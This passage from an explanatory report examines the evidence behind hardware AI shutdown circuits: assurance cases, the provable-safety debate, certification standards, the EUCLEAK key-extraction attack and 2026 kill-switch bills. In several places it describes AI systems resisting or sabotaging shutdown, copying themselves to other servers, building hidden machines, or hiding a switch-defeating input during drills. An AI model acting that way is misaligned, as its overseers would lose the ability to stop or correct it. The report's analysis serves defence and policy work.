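| B4. The authoriser signs only the licences it means to | Several key holders, written procedures | People | The key holders are independent |
| C1. Every operation goes through one of the two ports | Audit of the layout | People | The auditors saw all of it |
| C2. The properties express the claim | Review of two independently written versions | People | The writers don't share a misunderstanding |

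Only four of the ten leaves rest on proof. A press release about formal verification may refer to A1 alone.

If any leaf is false, the argument for the top claim fails. The chance that at least one is false is at least the doubt about the weakest leaf and at most the sum of all the doubts, even if the leaves are related. Suppose the doubt is 1 in 10,000 for each leaf that rests on proof, 1 in 100 for each measurement and 1 in 20 for each leaf that rests on people. That chance is then between 5% and 18%. A perfect solver would lower the upper figure by 0.04 percentage points, while halving the doubt about the layout audit would lower it by 2.5. These inputs are guesses, but their ranking is probably right for a circuit this small. HardFails reports that suitable properties could not be written even for many known bugs, which is a reason to worry about C2.

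A thorough case also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons why a leaf might be false, and answers each one. For B2, one defeater is malware that erases the record of used licences, and the answer is to keep the record in program memory. Without this step, an assurance case can just record what everyone already believes. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. The best person to look for defeaters is someone who gains nothing if the case succeeds.

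### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only defence greater intelligence can't overcome, because no adversary can do what is mathematically impossible. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in one place, expires after a set time or has a remote kill switch. They also propose sensors that erase the device's private keys when they detect tampering.

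*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, generalises the idea. It calls for a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and a physical device is not made of symbols. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that internal bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail. Nobody proved that the rover would land, or that a transistor in its computer wouldn't break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the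 failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson adds that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a deliberately simple cell's life, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He also doubts that AI will become good enough at this work before the danger arrives. Finally, he argues that a drone that provably couldn't crash would be very valuable, so if such proofs were remotely practical, some should already exist.

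Omohundro replied that engineers can design new machines to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He argued that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules based on those laws. He also reported that experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, which would make verified designs cheap.

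One objection to the point about physics is that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't give an unbroken chain of proof from atoms to devices. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibre and for semiconductors, and often fill the gaps between them with measurements. They also build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model.

Others replied that Dickson had attacked a broader claim than the one being made. Proving a DNA sequence harmless might require simulating human bodies, but a proof that a synthesiser refuses the sequences on a list only has to cover the synthesiser. A sceptical programmer made a similar distinction about software. It is realistic to prove that a program behaves as specified, whatever an attacker sends it, but much harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the proof would have to cover that server and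 every other one.

A small safety circuit is one of the easier cases. The top claim about the licence counter concerns operations and licences, not harm, so the proof doesn't need a model of the world. It doesn't need the missing data about starting states either, because a reset sets the allowance to 0 whatever it was before. Existing tools can handle a counter of this size, so the proof doesn't depend on better AI. The objection that such proofs don't exist is also weaker here, because Intel has proved much larger circuits, although those proofs concerned correct arithmetic and covered only the design, not the manufactured chips.

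Dickson's main objection does apply to the circuit. A1 is a statement about symbols, and A3 and A4 are meant to connect it to a piece of silicon. That connection is unusually good in ordinary use, but attackers use fault injection to try to break it.

Proof also covers only part of the claim that a device erases its keys after tampering. A solver can prove that a circuit erases the key one cycle after a sensor raises its signal, but only experiments can show whether the sensor detects a very thin drill.

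Defining harm remains difficult outside the circuit, where a monitor must decide whether to raise `stop` or an authoriser must decide whether to renew a licence. An AI system might also move to hardware without such a circuit. One critic imagined it building its own machines in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge. The end state he hopes for requires every AI system to run on one proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before then carries the most risk.

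If theorem proving took less effort, A1, A2, B1 and B2 would be easier to establish, but it would help little with the other six leaves. Language models already generate candidate invariants for circuits of this kind. A proof still has a practical advantage, because a buyer who has the RTL and the certificate can check it again without trusting the company that sells the chip.

### What certification demands

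Certification schemes have dealt for decades with the parts of a safety claim that rest on measurement or trust. Common Criteria, for example, is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate.

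The depth of the evaluation ranges from EAL1 to EAL7, and formal methods matter mainly at the top levels. EAL6 requires a formal model of the security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal account of its overall design. Few products have reached EAL7. One that has is a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT, which lets data through in one direction only. Like a safety circuit, it does so little that a formal description is manageable.

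A product certified at a high level can still be unsafe in some uses. If the security target assumed that no hostile software could reach the `reset` wire, an evaluator could certify even the circuit with one stored bit. The buyer has to read the assumptions, just as with a SAT proof.

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, such as the device that holds an authoriser's signing key. All four of its levels require a finite state model, which lists the module's states and what moves it from one to another, but none requires a machine-checked proof. At Level 4, the module's enclosure must be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and the module must erase its unprotected keys immediately on detection. This is close to the key erasure that Tegmark and Omohundro want, except that they want a guarantee and Level 4 requires only a high probability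 of detection.

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that has to prevent accidents. The general one, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. For an emergency stop that people rarely use, the strictest level allows an average of up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 attempts. The standard highly recommends formal methods for specifying software at this level and recommends them at the two levels below. In aviation, DO-254 lists formal methods among the ways to gain extra assurance about the most critical electronics. Under these standards, the licence counter would get credit for using the inverted copy to detect its own faults. But the standards' failure rates describe parts that break at random, so they don't apply when an adversary can cause a failure at will.

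The EUCLEAK attack shows how long a flaw can survive repeated evaluation. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published it in September 2024, after examining the cryptographic library on Infineon's security chips. People use these chips in YubiKeys, small devices for logging in to accounts, among many other products. The library makes a signature by choosing a fresh secret number k and computing:

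```
s = (h + r × d) / k      (all arithmetic modulo n)
```

Here d is the private key, h is a number computed from the message, and r and s form the signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and get the key:

```
d = (s × k − h) / r
```

The library divided by k using a form of Euclid's algorithm whose sequence of steps depends on the numbers involved. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during the division, worked out k from the timing, and recovered the key. He needed physical access to the device for a few minutes and roughly $11,000 of equipment.

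The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of attack resistance. Infineon had a patch, but it hadn't yet passed certification at the time of publication. Owners of affected YubiKeys couldn't install new firmware, so they had to replace the device or accept the risk.

The evaluation rules covered leaks of this kind, and evaluators looked for them by measuring and reviewing, but missed this one. Comparing two runs with different values of k would probably have revealed that the running time depended on the secret, provided someone had specified that it must not. An equivalence check between the library and the equation wouldn't have found the leak, because the signatures were correct.

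Petrie's security blocks store only a public key, so an attack like EUCLEAK couldn't extract a signing key from them. The authoriser's device, which holds the signing key, is a more likely target. A dishonest employee who had a few minutes alone with it could copy the key and issue licences. This would defeat B4 even though every proof remained valid.

### What lawmakers have asked for

In the United States, two bills in Congress and an executive order in California deal with shutting down AI systems. As far as their published terms show, none requires a hardware switch or a proof.

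The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the most detailed text. It applies to AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to maintain "a technical capability" to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The word "hardware" appears only in the definition of an AI system.

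After a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that capability. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and officials would get no direct access to its servers. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

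A safety circuit could meet part of this requirement by stopping a model from running, but a counter that monitors only two ports can't suspend one user's account. The bill also requires companies to preserve the model's weights after an order, so a circuit that stopped the system by erasing the only key to encrypted weights would break that rule.

Several provisions affect how much anyone would know about whether the switch works:

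- Officials must verify that a company has obeyed an order, through an audit, operational data, an inspection or another forensic review. The text requires no test of the switch before an emergency.
- Companies must confirm "as soon as practicable" that they have carried out an order. Like the property G(stop → F halted), this sets no deadline that a test could show they had missed.
- A technical defect that breaks the rules doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.
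- Nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence.

The bill also directs the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Nothing in the text would prevent those standards from recommending hardware or an assurance case. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917.

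Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection blocked unanimous consent, but the bill could still go through the ordinary process. Kennedy's public description doesn't mention hardware or how a company would show that its switch works.

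On 18 September, California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order doesn't itself impose a kill switch. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* reports that the study also had to consider whether an independent organisation should continually verify that the switch is effective.

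The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting the state order an immediate halt when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before court review. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations aren't binding and that the state has no such power today. Starting 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to create that power, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

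| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Evidence that the stop works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order one, and the company carries it out | Review after an order | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | None described | Fast route blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
| California's order and report | The company first, then the state if it doesn't act | Independent testing | Recommendations from November 2026, which need legislation |

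California's recommendations would require the most evidence. Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, CalMatters reports. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent specialists would regularly test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

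A successful drill shows that the switch worked once, against the model's behaviour that day. A drill can also test things that a SAT solver can't, such as whether staff answer the phone and whether the signal reaches every data centre. But an AI system that had found the one input that defeats the switch could withhold it during every drill and use it in a real shutdown.
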